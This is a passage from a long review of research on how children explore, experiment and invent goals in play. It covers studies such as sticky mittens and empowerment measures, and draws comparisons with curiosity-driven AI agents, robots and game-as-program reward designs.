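where σ is the amount of noise in the child's sense of number. Eight marbles against two is almost five times as easy as eight against six. Across 16 such pairs, the average time children spent exploring rose with the difficulty of the comparison, with a correlation of 0.95. The number of marbles actually in the box made no difference.

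Individual children varied much more than that correlation suggests, though 77 of the 96 did explore longer on harder comparisons. The children may also have compared the two numbers instead of imagining the sounds, since Siegel and colleagues found that the difference or ratio between the numbers predicted exploration well. That can't explain the results for the pencil and pillow, which involved no numbers. Judging by overall similarity doesn't explain the results either. In another experiment, children expected a small plastic elephant to be easier to tell by sound from a large elephant than from a small pig, even though other children judged the small elephant and the pig to be less alike than the two elephants.

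These results differ from those of the infant looking studies, where babies tended to look away once a sequence taught them little. The children shook difficult boxes for longer, even though each shake also gave little information. Having a question to answer probably gave them a reason to continue until they had enough evidence.

### Inefficient experiments

Preschoolers do not experiment methodically. Slightly more than half of the children who had good reason to test the beads one at a time never did so. A quarter of the children with the confounded red box failed to isolate both levers, and the children often pressed both levers together again, though they could learn nothing new by doing so. Cook and colleagues predicted that children would repeat themselves, mix experiments with other play, and fail if the problem had more variables or conflicted with their beliefs.

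Studies in schools find that students often struggle to design controlled experiments or to say what evidence would count against a hypothesis. Cook and colleagues suggest that this is because school problems are more complicated and students' beliefs about the subject get in the way. This is plausible, but it would also mean that the skill is unreliable on the kinds of problems scientists work on.

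Children may produce good evidence without learning from it, and Schulz and Bonawitz did not test whether the children worked out how the levers operated. They do cite a study in which preschoolers used evidence from their own play with a gear toy to work out its causal structure. Schulz and Bonawitz also recruited most of their participants at a science museum, where visitors may be unusually keen to explore. In *Play*, an encyclopedia review, Schulz (2025) notes that learning does not readily explain some play, such as chasing a pretend monster round a kitchen.

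The evidence therefore only partly supports the idea of the child as scientist. Children are drawn to a toy when they are uncertain about it, and uncertainty makes them more likely to take informative actions, but they do not reliably plan a series of experiments. An AI system built to copy only this behaviour would identify good questions but be slow to answer some of them.

### What a demonstration rules out

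Children learn a great deal from other people, but a lesson can reduce their exploration. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues showed this in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011) with 85 preschoolers and a toy made of coloured pipes. The toy could squeak, light up and play notes, and it had a hidden mirror. In the taught group, an adult said she would show the child how her toy worked, then pulled a tube to make it squeak. In the interrupted group, she did the same but immediately said she had to go and do something else. In the accident group, she seemed to discover the squeak by chance, and in the last group she showed the child nothing. The children then played alone for as long as they liked.

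| | Taught | Interrupted | Accident | Nothing shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing time (seconds) | 119 | 180 | 133 | 206 |
| Kinds of action | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Share of time on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | – |
| Other functions found, out of 3 | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.15 |

The taught children did less on every measure except playing with the squeaker. They tried fewer kinds of action even in the first minute, so stopping sooner does not fully explain the difference.

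This narrowing can be rational. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that the toy only squeaks and that it squeaks and lights up. A helpful teacher who knew about a light would probably demonstrate it. Say there is only a 10% chance that she would leave it out. If the toy only squeaks, she is certain to show just the squeak. By Bayes' rule, after a lesson with no light, the probability that there is one falls from 50% to

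$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5} \approx 9\%$$

An adult is equally likely to pull the tube by accident whether or not the toy has a light, so the probability of a light stays at 50% and the child still has good reason to look for one. An interruption has a similar effect, because the teacher might have been about to show more. The taught children reached a false conclusion because the adult broke the usual rule of teaching by not showing them three of the toy's functions.

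A second experiment tested whether children's exploration depends on who is being taught. A teacher should choose what to show according to what the pupil already knows, so a child who is watching can infer more from a lesson for another child than from one for an adult. As predicted, children restricted their exploration after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after watching her teach an adult.

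Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, repeated parts of the first experiment in a study of 148 Hungarian preschoolers and confirmed part of its result. On average, children tried 4.4 kinds of action after a lesson and 6.2 after an interrupted one. They also found fewer other functions after the lesson (0.72 against 1.34), but the planned comparison across groups was not significant once the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Playing time did not differ.

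The new part of the study let children find a function before the adult told them that this was how to play with the toy. They spent about as much of their time on that function as the taught children did, but they tried an average of 5.8 kinds of action. Being told how to play with a toy does not seem to limit exploration much if the child has already discovered the function herself. However, the researchers replaced 10 children who would not explore or could not find a function, which may have left a more adventurous group. Zsoldos and Király also cite evidence that a teacher can ask an open question about a toy without discouraging children from exploring it.

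### Childhood as a time to explore

Any learner has to divide its time between exploring, which may reveal something better, and exploiting what it already knows. Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, argues that people explore as children and use what they learned as adults. Children are free to explore widely because adults feed and protect them for many years. Across many species, longer immaturity tends to go with a relatively larger brain and more reliance on learning. Chickens, by contrast, hatch with capable but narrow abilities and mature quickly.

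Gopnik compares this pattern to simulated annealing, a method computers use to search for a good solution. The program makes a random change to its current solution and keeps it if the result is better. If the result is worse by an amount Δ, it still keeps the change with probability

$$e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where T is called the temperature. For a change that makes things worse by 1, the probability is 61% at a temperature of 2 but less than 1% at a temperature of 0.2. The program starts hot, so that it can leave a mediocre solution and find a better one far away, then cools down and improves the details. On Gopnik's account, children search for explanations at a high temperature and adults at a low one.

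The best-known evidence comes from *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014). As Gopnik describes the task, children and adults saw a machine that lit up when certain blocks were on it. For some participants, single blocks set it off, and for others it needed a combination. They then saw new blocks in a pattern that fitted either rule, and had to make the machine go. Children and adults had both thought the single-block rule more likely at the start, and they applied it equally well. Children were substantially better than adults at applying the combination rule. Gopnik reports that her group found the same pattern with low-income children and adults in Peru and in the American Head Start programme.

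Children may do better here because they know less. *When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)* (Gopnik, Griffiths and Lucas, 2015) considers this explanation alongside the idea that young minds are more flexible by nature. Suppose the evidence is ten times as likely under the combination rule. An adult who gave that rule a 5% chance beforehand should now give it 34%, and will still bet on single blocks. A child who began at 25% should reach 77% and switch. Both have used Bayes' rule in the same way, so the result doesn't require children to search more randomly, or at a "higher temperature". This matters for machine design because giving a machine weak initial beliefs is different from making its search more random.

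In another experiment that Gopnik describes, some blocks earned a reward on a machine and others brought a penalty, depending on both colour and pattern. After one penalty from a black striped block, for example, adults tended to avoid every black block, so they never found out that black spotted ones earned a reward. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks and learned the rule. Their persistence helped because colour alone did not determine the result. If all black blocks had brought a penalty, the adults' caution would have been the better policy.

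Gopnik acknowledges that adults almost always do better than children on laboratory tasks and may explore more widely in some settings. Young children are good at imagining new uses for a familiar object but worse than adults at making a useful new tool, which also takes planning and control. The effect of age also depends on the task, which would not happen if a single temperature fell steadily from birth to adulthood. On a physical task similar to the one with the blocks, adolescents, like adults, were much less likely than younger children to infer the unusual rule. When the task was to explain people's behaviour, adolescents were more open to an unusual explanation than school-age children or adults.

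## How acting on objects shapes early concepts

An infant can learn from handling an object even when she has no question about it. If she picks up a cup and turns it over, she sees its base and its inside, feels the rim and hears it hit the table, while a baby who only looks at the cup on a shelf sees one side. Handling objects changes the data a baby learns from. Psychologists have tried to find out whether it also changes her concepts, but this is hard to establish because babies who handle objects a lot may differ from other babies in many other ways.

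### The view from a baby's head

The psychologist Chen Yu records what babies see using a headband with three cameras, two pointed at the eyes and one outwards. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes Yu's laboratory in Austin, a furnished apartment with nearly 30 more cameras in the ceiling and walls, where families go about ordinary activities. Yu's first finding came from his own children. He used to point at things and tell them to look, but the recordings showed that they couldn't see what he was pointing at.

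Slone, Smith and Yu (2019), in *Self-generated variability in object images predicts vocabulary growth*, used head cameras to measure how much the image of each toy changed from moment to moment as 15-month-olds handled it during play. The infants who gave themselves more varied views learned more words over the next six months. Seeing a toy from many angles may make it easier to recognise, and so easier to connect with a name. But this is a correlation, and it might have other explanations. An alert or dexterous child might both turn toys over more and learn words faster, and parents who talk a lot might also hand their children more toys.

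With machines, researchers can keep the learner the same and change only what it sees. *Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning* (Bambach, Crandall and colleagues, 2018) did this with video from toddlers and parents who wore cameras while they played with the same toys. Networks trained on the toddlers' images recognised the toys better than networks trained on the parents' images. The networks were otherwise alike, so the images must explain the difference. The toddlers' images included many large, clear views of each toy and a wider range of unusual views. It is less clear how much of the benefit came from handling the toys, because a toddler's short arms also bring whatever she holds close to her face.

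In recent work on pointing, Yu and his colleagues tracked the eyes of parents and toddlers as they read a picture book together. According to Oppenheimer, children's pointing did more than their parents' to organise attention and reduce uncertainty about what a word meant, and children learned words more efficiently when they led. Here too the children chose when to point, so they may have pointed most at pictures whose names they were ready to learn. In the study described earlier, infants of 20 to 23 months who used their gaze to choose what to see next learned no more words than passive infants.

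### Sticky mittens

To test whether action itself makes a difference, researchers need to give some babies more of it than others. Infants usually begin to reach successfully for objects at 4 to 6 months. Needham, Barrett and Peterman (2002) gave 3-month-olds an early start with mittens covered in soft Velcro and toys covered in the matching hooks. A baby who swatted at a toy found it stuck to her hand and could then lift it, bang it or bring it to her face.

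Parents ran the training for 10 minutes a day over two weeks. Afterwards, the trained infants reached for toys seven times in four minutes, and untrained infants five times. They also looked at the training toys for about twice as long as the untrained infants did, but looked at new toys no longer. The untrained infants had gone without the mittens, the toys and the extra play with a parent, so the comparison could not show which of these had helped.

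Later studies added a comparison group whose parents moved the toys and touched them to the baby's hands. In Libertus and Needham (2010), the time infants spent reaching and grasping rose from 12% to 30% with sticky mittens and from 5% to 12% in the comparison group. The mittens group gained more percentage points, but both groups ended at about two and a half times their starting level. In their review of the field, *The sticky mittens paradigm*, van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020) point out that the groups started at different levels. They add that several later papers reused the same infants as a comparison, which leaves only five independent sets of data on reaching. Two showed an immediate benefit, one showed a benefit only two months later, and two showed none.

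In a later, larger test in Sweden, *A Pre-registered sticky mittens study*, van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 96 infants to sticky mittens, observation or no training. They attached motion sensors to each infant's thumb and index finger and set out their main analyses in advance. Across all three groups, infants went from reaching in 2.5 of 8 trials to 4.0. The mittens made no difference to this improvement, to how smoothly infants reached or to how they opened their hands. Parents in the mittens group logged an average of about 90 of a possible 140 minutes of training, but the result was the same when the researchers left out infants with less than an hour. Babies of this age improve quickly anyway, so without a good comparison group, researchers could easily credit the mittens with that improvement.

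### Understanding someone else's reach

The mittens may help infants more with understanding other people. An adult who sees a hand move towards a ball usually thinks the person is reaching for it. Reaching for something is a concept in the sense used here, because it groups many different movements and lets the adult predict where the hand will go if the ball moves.

Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005), in *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions*, tested whether infants see a reach as directed at a particular object. Thirty infants played with sticky mittens for 200 seconds, either before or after a looking test, with the order chosen at random. In the test, an actor wearing a similar mitten repeatedly reached for the same one of two toys, a ball and a bear, until the infant lost interest. The researchers then swapped the toys' positions, and the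 actor sometimes reached for the same toy in its new place and sometimes for the other toy, which was now in the old place. Of the 15 infants who had already played with the mittens, 11 looked longer when the actor reached for the other toy, compared with 4 of the 15 who had not yet played.

Random assignment makes it likely that the play caused this difference. A correlation provides weaker evidence. Among the infants who played first, those who spent more time looking at a toy while touching it with the mittens responded more strongly to the change of toy (r = 0.57). Neither looking at the toys without touching them nor handling them before the mittens went on predicted the response. These results make it less likely that the babies who responded were just more attentive or more advanced, but the group was too small to rule that out.

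The experiment also leaves open what the infants learned from those 200 seconds. In *Learning from their own actions*, Gerson and Woodward compared 30 infants who used the mittens with 30 who watched someone else handle the toys, and acting had an effect that watching did not. But the benefit disappeared when the actor in the looking test reached for unfamiliar toys. An infant who fully understood that people reach for things should have shown the benefit with unfamiliar toys too.

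Infants may also have some concept of a goal before they can reach. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, reports that untrained 3-month-olds can work out what a reach is for if they see the right evidence. Infants who saw an actor reach for one object wherever it was inferred that the object was the goal, and those who saw an actor reach to one place whatever was there inferred that the place was the goal. They made neither inference when the actor moved passively. This suggests a different reading of the mittens experiment. Before the swap, the actor had always reached for the same toy in the same place, so the evidence was confounded, as it was when the two levers were pressed together. The infants who failed may have lacked a reason to favour the toy over the place, and a few minutes with the mittens may have supplied one. Liu and Almeida (2022),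 in *Knowing before doing*, likewise describe conditions under which untrained infants expect people to reach efficiently for particular objects.

van den Berg and Gredebäck count six independent studies in which sticky mittens improved infants' perception of other people's actions, and they regard this effect as robust. They also see a puzzle in it. Researchers had assumed that babies understand reaching better because they have become better at it, yet the evidence that the mittens improve reaching is poor. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), in *Exploring infant action processing*, offer a way out, which is that the benefit may come from the information that acting produces, such as what happens when a hand meets a toy, and not from motor skill. That seems the best explanation so far. But the Swedish study, the most careful test of the training, reported only on reaching and grasping,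 and left its tests of social perception for a later paper.

Training can still help once infants have begun to handle objects well. In *Infant action understanding*, Chung, Filippi and Woodward (2024) taught 9-month-olds to use a tool, which improved the infants' understanding of another person's actions. Infants who had been less skilled at using one object to get another benefited most.

The results for concepts of objects are mixed. In one experiment that van den Berg and Gredebäck review, 4.5-month-old infants saw a red ball touch a green one. Only those who had used sticky mittens, rather than ordinary ones, noticed when the causal order was reversed, and the skill didn't carry over to new situations. In another experiment, training had no effect on whether 4-month-olds could recognise an object after it rotated. Within the trained group, though, infants who had looked at and touched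 the toys more did better on the rotation test, a correlation that on its own would have made the training look effective.

### Measuring control in bits

A baby in sticky mittens discovers that swatting reliably has an effect. Some researchers have suggested that this predictability makes her want to keep reaching, though the mittens studies can't test the idea. Older evidence comes from babies too young to reach for much. In 1969, Carolyn Rovee and David Rovee tied a ribbon from an infant's ankle to a mobile above the crib, so that each kick moved the mobile. Infants of about 10 weeks roughly tripled their kicking rate within minutes. Kicking did not increase in this way when an experimenter moved the mobile regardless of what the baby did, so excitement at the moving mobile can't be the whole explanation.

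Empowerment is a measure of this kind of control. It is how much an agent's choice of action can determine what happens next, measured in bits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) defined it as the greatest possible mutual information between the action A and the next state S′:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S') = \max_{p(a)} \sum_{a,s'} p(a)\,p(s' \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid a)}{p(s')}$$

Here p(a) is how often the agent takes action a, p(s′ | a) is the probability of the next state s′ after that action, and p(s′) is the overall probability of s′. If an outcome is more likely after the action than it is overall, the fraction is above 1 and its logarithm is positive. If the action makes no difference, the fraction is 1 and the logarithm is 0.

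| What the baby can do | What happens | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Kick or lie still | The mobile moves only after a kick | 1 bit |
| Move either arm or either leg | Each limb rings a different bell | 2 bits |
| Kick or lie still | The mobile moves after 90% of kicks, and 10% of the time when she lies still | 0.53 bits |
| Kick or lie still | A motor moves the mobile at random | 0 bits |

In the first row, each action is equally likely and leads to its own outcome, so the fraction is 1/0.5 and the answer is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Four actions with four reliable outcomes give log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The formula takes the maximum over all possible action probabilities because empowerment depends on what the agent could do. A baby who kicks 90% of the time transmits 0.47 bits to the mobile, but she could transmit 1 bit if she kicked half the time.

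Noise doesn't increase empowerment, so a television that switches to a random channel whichever button the agent presses provides 0 bits. An agent that seeks empowerment also tends to keep its options open. In the middle of a room, moves in four directions lead to four different places, which gives 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it is, so only three outcomes are possible and empowerment falls to 1.58 bits.

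Empowerment is an incomplete model of a baby's curiosity. The mobile still gives her 1 bit of empowerment after she has mastered it, so a baby who sought only empowerment would have no reason to stop kicking, even though her learning progress would have fallen to zero. Empowerment also treats all distinguishable outcomes as equally worth controlling. And an agent has to know what its actions do before it can calculate its empowerment. Looking further ahead takes much more computation, since with four actions there are more than a million possible sequences of ten steps.

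Babies who kick to move a mobile may only want to see it move, so it is hard to show that they want control for its own sake. Watson and Ramey (1972) gave 8-week-olds a mobile that turned when they pressed their heads against a pillow, and mothers reported a great deal of smiling and cooing. They reported less when the mobile turned regardless of what the infant did. Since both groups saw the same movement, this is some evidence that babies enjoy the control itself, although mothers' reports are not a very objective measure.

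### An agent that looked for its own mistakes

*Learning to Play with Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system that learned about objects by acting on them. The agent could move around a simulated room, turn and push objects within reach. Besides its world model, it had a second network that learned to predict how large the world model's error would be after each possible action, and the agent favoured actions with a large predicted error.

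At first, the agent had trouble predicting the results of almost everything it did, including how its view would change when it turned. It learned to predict the effects of its own motion first. After that, it made few prediction errors in empty parts of the room, and it spent more time looking at objects and pushing them. When there were two objects in the room, it also brought them together. The visual features it learned were better for recognizing objects than those learned by an agent that acted at random.

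This order resembles a baby's, though no one programmed it. The agent learned about objects because they were still hard to predict after its own motion had become easy. Random behaviour was a fairly weak baseline, as it was for Poli's curious networks. Because the reward was a form of prediction error, this agent too could have become stuck watching unpredictable noise, such as television static.

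### A robot that learned to follow commands

Theodore Tinker, Kenji Doya and Jun Tani took the idea further in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (*Science Advances*, July 2026). Their simulated robot looked like a small crane truck, with two independently driven wheels and a jointed arm. It had a camera with only 16 by 16 pixels, 16 touch sensors and a sense of its arm's position. In each trial, the robot faced two objects and heard a command such as "push left magenta dumbbell". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes made 180 possible commands. The researchers trained the robot on 60 of these and tested it on the other 120.

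The commands had precise definitions. To watch an object, for instance, the robot had to face it from 6 to 10 metres away for six steps in a row. A trial ended when the robot succeeded or after 30 steps. A second voice named any goal the robot reached, even if it was not the one in the command. If the robot was told to watch the red pillar but went up close to it instead, it would hear the words for what it had done.

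The reward at each step had three parts:

$$r_t + \eta\,D_{KL}\big[q(z_t)\,\|\,p(z_t)\big] + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi)$$

The first part, r_t, was an external reward for carrying out the command. The second part rewarded curiosity, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence that Poli and colleagues used with infants. It compared the robot's beliefs about its situation, z_t, before its latest sensations, p(z_t), with its beliefs after them, q(z_t). The third part, the entropy of the policy π, rewarded varied movement. The weights η and α set how much curiosity and variety counted, respectively.

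The policy learned to seek changes in belief, while the world model learned to predict accurately and keep those changes small. Once the model could predict the result of an action, that action earned less curiosity reward, which encouraged the robot to try something else. *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, a release from the researchers' institute, OIST, says that robots in the middle of training often knocked objects over, although no command required it.

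The researchers trained ten robots in each condition, and the curious ones learned much faster:

| Robots | Training trials | Success on untrained commands |
|---|---|---|
| Curious | 60,000 | 85.1% |
| Without curiosity | 60,000 | 41% |
| Without curiosity | 120,000 | 80.8% |

This comparison isolates a cause, unlike the correlation between toddlers' object views and their vocabularies, because the researchers switched the curiosity reward on or off and kept the rest of the system the same. It also shows that curiosity was not essential, since the robots without it nearly caught up when they had twice as long. Tinker and colleagues conclude that curiosity mainly speeds up learning. Robots did best when they were curious about the voice that described their actions as well as about sight, touch and their own position. That voice may have made trying many different things especially worthwhile.

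### From separate commands to concepts

To carry out a command it has not practised, a robot has to combine what it knows about the verb, the colour and the shape. Early in training, the robots succeeded mostly on commands they had practised, and they learned to handle new combinations later. Halfway through training, the network's representations of the verbs were arranged somewhat differently for different colours. By the end, the arrangement repeated across colours, which suggests that the robot now represented the action separately from the object's colour.

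The robot's world model also improved with training. The researchers let a robot see the first moment of a trial, then replaced input from its camera and other senses with its own predictions. A fully trained robot could still touch the top of a yellow pillar, but a half-trained one wandered off and looked at an object that did not exist.

Robots with a smaller vocabulary did much worse on new combinations. With only 48 possible commands, their success on untrained ones fell to 29%. Tinker and colleagues attribute the difference to the other robots' richer set of combinations. But they always trained on a third of the commands, so the robots with the small vocabulary practised only 16, while the others practised 60. Some of the difference may come from the number of examples.

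The robots learned the verbs in a less clear order than the researchers had expected. They took longest to learn to push an object left or right, which required the arm. They learned the other four verbs at about the same speed, even though watching an object seems simpler than touching its top.

In another experiment, the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands. Each robot had to go near the green pole when it heard "watch magenta pillar", and watch the magenta pillar when it heard "be near green pole". In nine of ten robots, success on these commands rose, fell and then rose again to a higher level. With the ordinary meanings, success rose steadily in all ten. Children follow a similar U-shaped curve with irregular verbs. Many first say "went", then switch to "goed" as they learn the general rule, and later return to "went".

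The network's internal representations help explain the dip. In the one robot the researchers illustrate, the command to watch the magenta pillar sat among the other "watch" commands halfway through training, as if the robot were applying the verb's general meaning. By the end, the command had moved to the "be near" group. The researchers compare this reorganisation to the redescription of knowledge in children. But the robots succeeded on the exceptions only 51% of the time on average, with individual scores from 5% to 90%. A learner also doesn't need curiosity or a body to show such a dip, because Rumelhart and McClelland reported one in 1986 in a network that learned only the past tenses of English verbs.

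Tinker and colleagues are careful about the comparison with children. Their design did much better than a standard reinforcement learning program they tried, but they did not set out to show that it beats other AI systems. They also describe 60,000 trials as slow. Their robots began with no knowledge and faced full three-part commands from the first trial. A child has months of experience with objects and people before she understands much language, and she starts with single words. She can also share attention with a parent, copy what the parent does and show that she is confused. The robots received an accurate description whenever they reached a goal but could not ask questions, and the researchers want future versions to be able to request help or an easier task.

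## How children invent goals in play

The robots in those experiments always had a command to carry out, but children at play often have none, so they make up their own goals. Many of these goals are pointless. A child decides to go down the slide backwards or cross the dining room without touching the floor, though the ordinary way is easier and takes her to the same place.

Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz think this is awkward for anyone who explains exploratory play as a search for information, as Schulz had often done. A child who only wanted to know something should find it out with as little effort as she can. Practice explains some of the extra effort, since a toddler who climbs everything gets better at climbing. But children also blow peas off their plates long after they have learned to blow. Chu and Schulz wanted to know whether such unnecessary effort is typical of play, which they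 believed no experiment had tested.

### The same task in play and for a purpose

The first experiment tested whether children treat wasted effort as a sign of play. Twenty-four children aged 3 to 6 saw three stories, each with two characters who did the same thing in different ways. In one story, for example, one character ran straight to a box to fetch a key, while the other hopped round in a spiral. When the experimenter asked who was playing, 14 children picked the wasteful character in all three stories, and 9 did so in two. This is fairly weak evidence, because the wasteful actions were also more eye-catching and the experimenter knew which answer she expected.

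The next experiment tested how children themselves behave. One room had a cup of pencils on a low desk and more pencils on the wall, some so high that a child had to jump to reach them. In the other room, a box of stickers sat in the middle of a spiral path on the carpet. The 38 children, aged 4 and 5, each fetched something from one room because the experimenter said she needed it, and something from the other as part of a game.

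Children mostly took the easy way when they were helping and a harder way when they were playing. The contrast was sharpest with the stickers, where all 19 helpers went straight to the box but 12 of the 19 players took a detour or made the trip harder in some other way. One child went round the spiral five times and at one point put the stickers back to do another lap. With the pencils, 7 of the 19 helpers also reached for the wall, and the difference between helping and playing was not significant.

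In two further experiments, children had to search for something. A ball was equally likely to be in a single drawer or somewhere in a set of 12. A child who wants the ball should start with the single drawer, because opening it gives her 1 bit of information on average, while opening one of the 12 gives her only 0.25 bits. She can expect to open 4.25 drawers if she starts with the single one and 9.75 if she starts with the set. Another version used toys with two or eight buttons, and the child looked for a button that played music. Children first searched to achieve a goal, such as getting a ball to roll down a ramp, and then played hide-and-seek with the other materials.

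| Task | Age | Harder option, for a purpose | Harder option, in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching | 4–5 | 7 of 38 | 25 of 38 |
| Searching, first experiment | 4–5 | 9 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Searching, repeat | 4–5 | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Searching, repeat | 3 | 17 of 29 | 22 of 29 |

The older children generally understood the choice, since 59 of the 80 said that the smaller set would be easier to search. Only 12 of the 29 three-year-olds said so. The three-year-olds tended to choose the larger set whatever the reason for searching, and may not have compared the two sets at all.

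Once children had taken on a harder task, they approached it sensibly. All 13 who went for a pencil on the wall during play reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who took a roundabout route to the stickers kept to the spiral. Of the 22 who had to try several buttons on the larger toy, 18 pressed them in order. Chu and Schulz call this conditionally rational, because the child adopts an odd goal and then pursues it efficiently. Their efficiency counts against the view that play is useful mainly because it is random.

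The fetching experiment is more convincing than the searches. In the hide-and-seek game, the experimenter asked which drawers the child wanted to play with, and a child could reasonably take this to mean that the ball would be in the drawers she chose. She would then already know where the ball was if she chose a single drawer, while finding it among 12 would give her log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of information. A child who simply enjoyed gaining information would therefore choose the 12 drawers too. That enjoyment is a much less plausible explanation for a second lap of the spiral in the fetching experiment.

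Chu and Schulz raise another doubt. Because they told the children to play, the children may have been showing what they thought the word meant. In *Explore, Exploit, Create*, Diggs-Galligan, Chu and colleagues (2021) gave 140 adults and 19 children aged 3 to 8 more freedom in a free-play study. The participants invented a wide variety of goals and went to trouble to reach them, though they received no outside reward.

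### Why a worthless goal might be useful

Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2024), in *In praise of folly*, argue that a goal can help a person think even if she gains nothing by reaching it. A goal contains information about what would count as success, which she can use to come up with plans and reject bad ones.

A child asked to think of a new use for cushions has very little to go on. If she wants to cross the room without touching the floor, she knows she needs things to stand on that are close enough together and won't slide. She can rule out some plans before trying them, and she may end up using a row of cushions as stepping stones. The goal was silly, but the same idea would get her across a muddy path.

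Ideas can also spread without the goals that led to them. *The Red Spots Are Now Lava, We Shouldn't Step on Them*, a paper on shared pretend play, quotes Chu and Schulz's earlier point that ideas from play can be "decoupled from the problems that inspired them". Another child can copy the stepping stones and use them for something else, just as children copy motives from other people. Chu and colleagues suggest that this is one way cultures build up new ideas over generations.

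Chu and Schulz argue that a child can't rely on choosing the most informative exploration to give her new ideas, because she can only calculate the expected information from actions and questions she has already thought of. An arbitrary rule forces her to try methods she would otherwise have ignored. Chu and Schulz compare this to the choice between exploring and exploiting, except that the child is choosing how to explore. She can keep using the ways that have worked so far or look for new ones.

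A goal can guide thinking only if the person keeps it for a while. Chu's doctoral thesis, *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism* (2023), reports that adults and children stuck with goals they had chosen even when easier ones were available. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue that such persistence can be useful because it saves mental effort, protects a plan from interference and keeps people motivated when rewards are distant or intangible. These benefits would apply to work as much as to play, so persistence is consistent with Chu's theory but only weak evidence for it.

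The theory's main weakness is that the experiments do not test its central claim. They show that children go to needless effort, but Chu and Schulz did not measure whether this led the children to new ideas, and they describe their account of what play is for as speculative. A direct test might let some children invent problems with a set of objects while others only investigated the same objects, and then give both groups an unfamiliar task.

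### Other theories of play

Rival theories make different predictions about what children should choose to play and what they should gain from it:

| What play is | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Practice for adult skills | Children choose skills they have not mastered, and those who play more become more skilled adults |
| A search for learnable surprise | Children go where they are learning fastest and leave when they stop learning |
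| A by-product of useful behaviour | Play reuses actions that are useful elsewhere, and missing it does no harm |
| A way to generate ideas and plans | Children invent problems even when they have little to learn, and their ideas turn up later in other tasks |

The theory that play is practice for adult skills is one of the oldest, and it fits the fact that children in many cultures play with small versions of adult tools. But in her encyclopedia review, Schulz finds little evidence that play produces adult skill. Kittens that grew up without toys hunted as well in adulthood as kittens that had them, and young meerkats' play did not predict how well they later hunted or defended territory. There is also little evidence that pretend play improves children's language or social skills. These findings don't rule out practice altogether, since kittens without toys can presumably practice hunting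 on other objects.

The kittens fit the by-product theory better. Similarly, dolphins catch fish by surrounding them with bubbles, and they may blow bubbles out of habit when there are no fish. Animals also make things harder for themselves in play, but Chu and Schulz note that they do so in ways closely related to how their species lives and moves. A child can make up a rule unrelated to any of her habits. A defender of the theory could reply that inventing goals is itself a useful ability, and that children play when they have nothing important to use it on. That version is very hard to tell apart from Chu's theory until someone shows that play has later benefits.

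Play might also bring a group closer together, or show others that an animal is healthy. But Schulz reports that time spent playing in youth does not predict less aggression or more cohesion in any species studied. Neither idea explains why a child would choose one game over another, which is what a builder of learning machines would most want to know.

The strongest rival explanation is that children look for surprises they can learn from, which accounts for much of what they do with ambiguous toys. It can also explain why children sometimes make a task harder than it needs to be, since a task that is too easy has nothing left to teach them. Rule and colleagues (2023) found in *Fun isn't easy* that children aged 5 to 10 set themselves easier goals when they wanted to win than when they were playing for fun. This suggests that children adjust the difficulty to suit their purpose. When they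 don't need to win, a harder goal may well offer them more to learn.

But a 4-year-old already knows how to walk along a line, and she can't learn much from a fifth lap. Explaining that lap by learning the researchers have not noticed, such as better balance, leaves the theory without a clear prediction unless someone measures that learning. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to be the attraction either, since few children would walk twice as far to the school bus for pleasure, as Chu and Schulz point out. Children may enjoy choosing the extra effort for themselves, and they often mention having a choice when researchers ask them what makes an activity play.

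These theories are compatible, and different kinds of play may have different explanations. Learning probably explains much of what a child does with a new toy, but less of what she does with a familiar one.

### Writing a game as a program

Researchers who want to study invented goals, or give them to machines, need a precise way to write them down. Goals in reinforcement learning often describe only a final state, such as a red cube on top of a blue one. The goal of a game may also depend on how the player reached that state. For example, a ball in the bin might count only if the player threw it from behind a line.

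Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, collected 98 games from adults on an online research platform. Each participant explored a simulation of a child's bedroom with balls, blocks and a bin, then invented and described a one-player game with a scoring system. The researchers translated the descriptions into programs by hand.

One participant used a golf ball near the door to mark where the player must stand. In simplified form, the program looks like this:

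```
SETUP   golf ball stays near the door
PLAY    once: agent holds ball, next to golf ball and door
        hold: agent does not hold ball, ball in motion
        once: ball not in motion, ball in bin
END     three different balls thrown,
        or the same ball thrown more than once
SCORE   10 points for each different ball that lands in bin
```

"Once" means a condition must be true at some moment, and "hold" means it must stay true for a while. The conditions in the three lines under PLAY must be met in order. If a player throws three balls from the mark and two land in the bin, she gets 20 points. If she walks over and drops a ball straight in, she gets nothing, because she wasn't at the mark when she last held it. Here a single condition, "next to golf ball and door", adds the needless effort that interested Chu and Schulz. Without it, the game would be the same but easier.

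The program turns a record of behaviour into a score, so it could serve directly as the reward for a learning machine. Researchers can also use it to see which parts people reuse. Davidson and colleagues found 126 different structures in the games, ignoring which objects were involved. The five most common made up nearly half of all uses, while 63 appeared only once. People seem to have built their games largely from familiar parts and added an occasional idea of their own. They also relied on common sense about objects, so although some threw blocks, nobody tried to stack balls.

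### A program that makes up games

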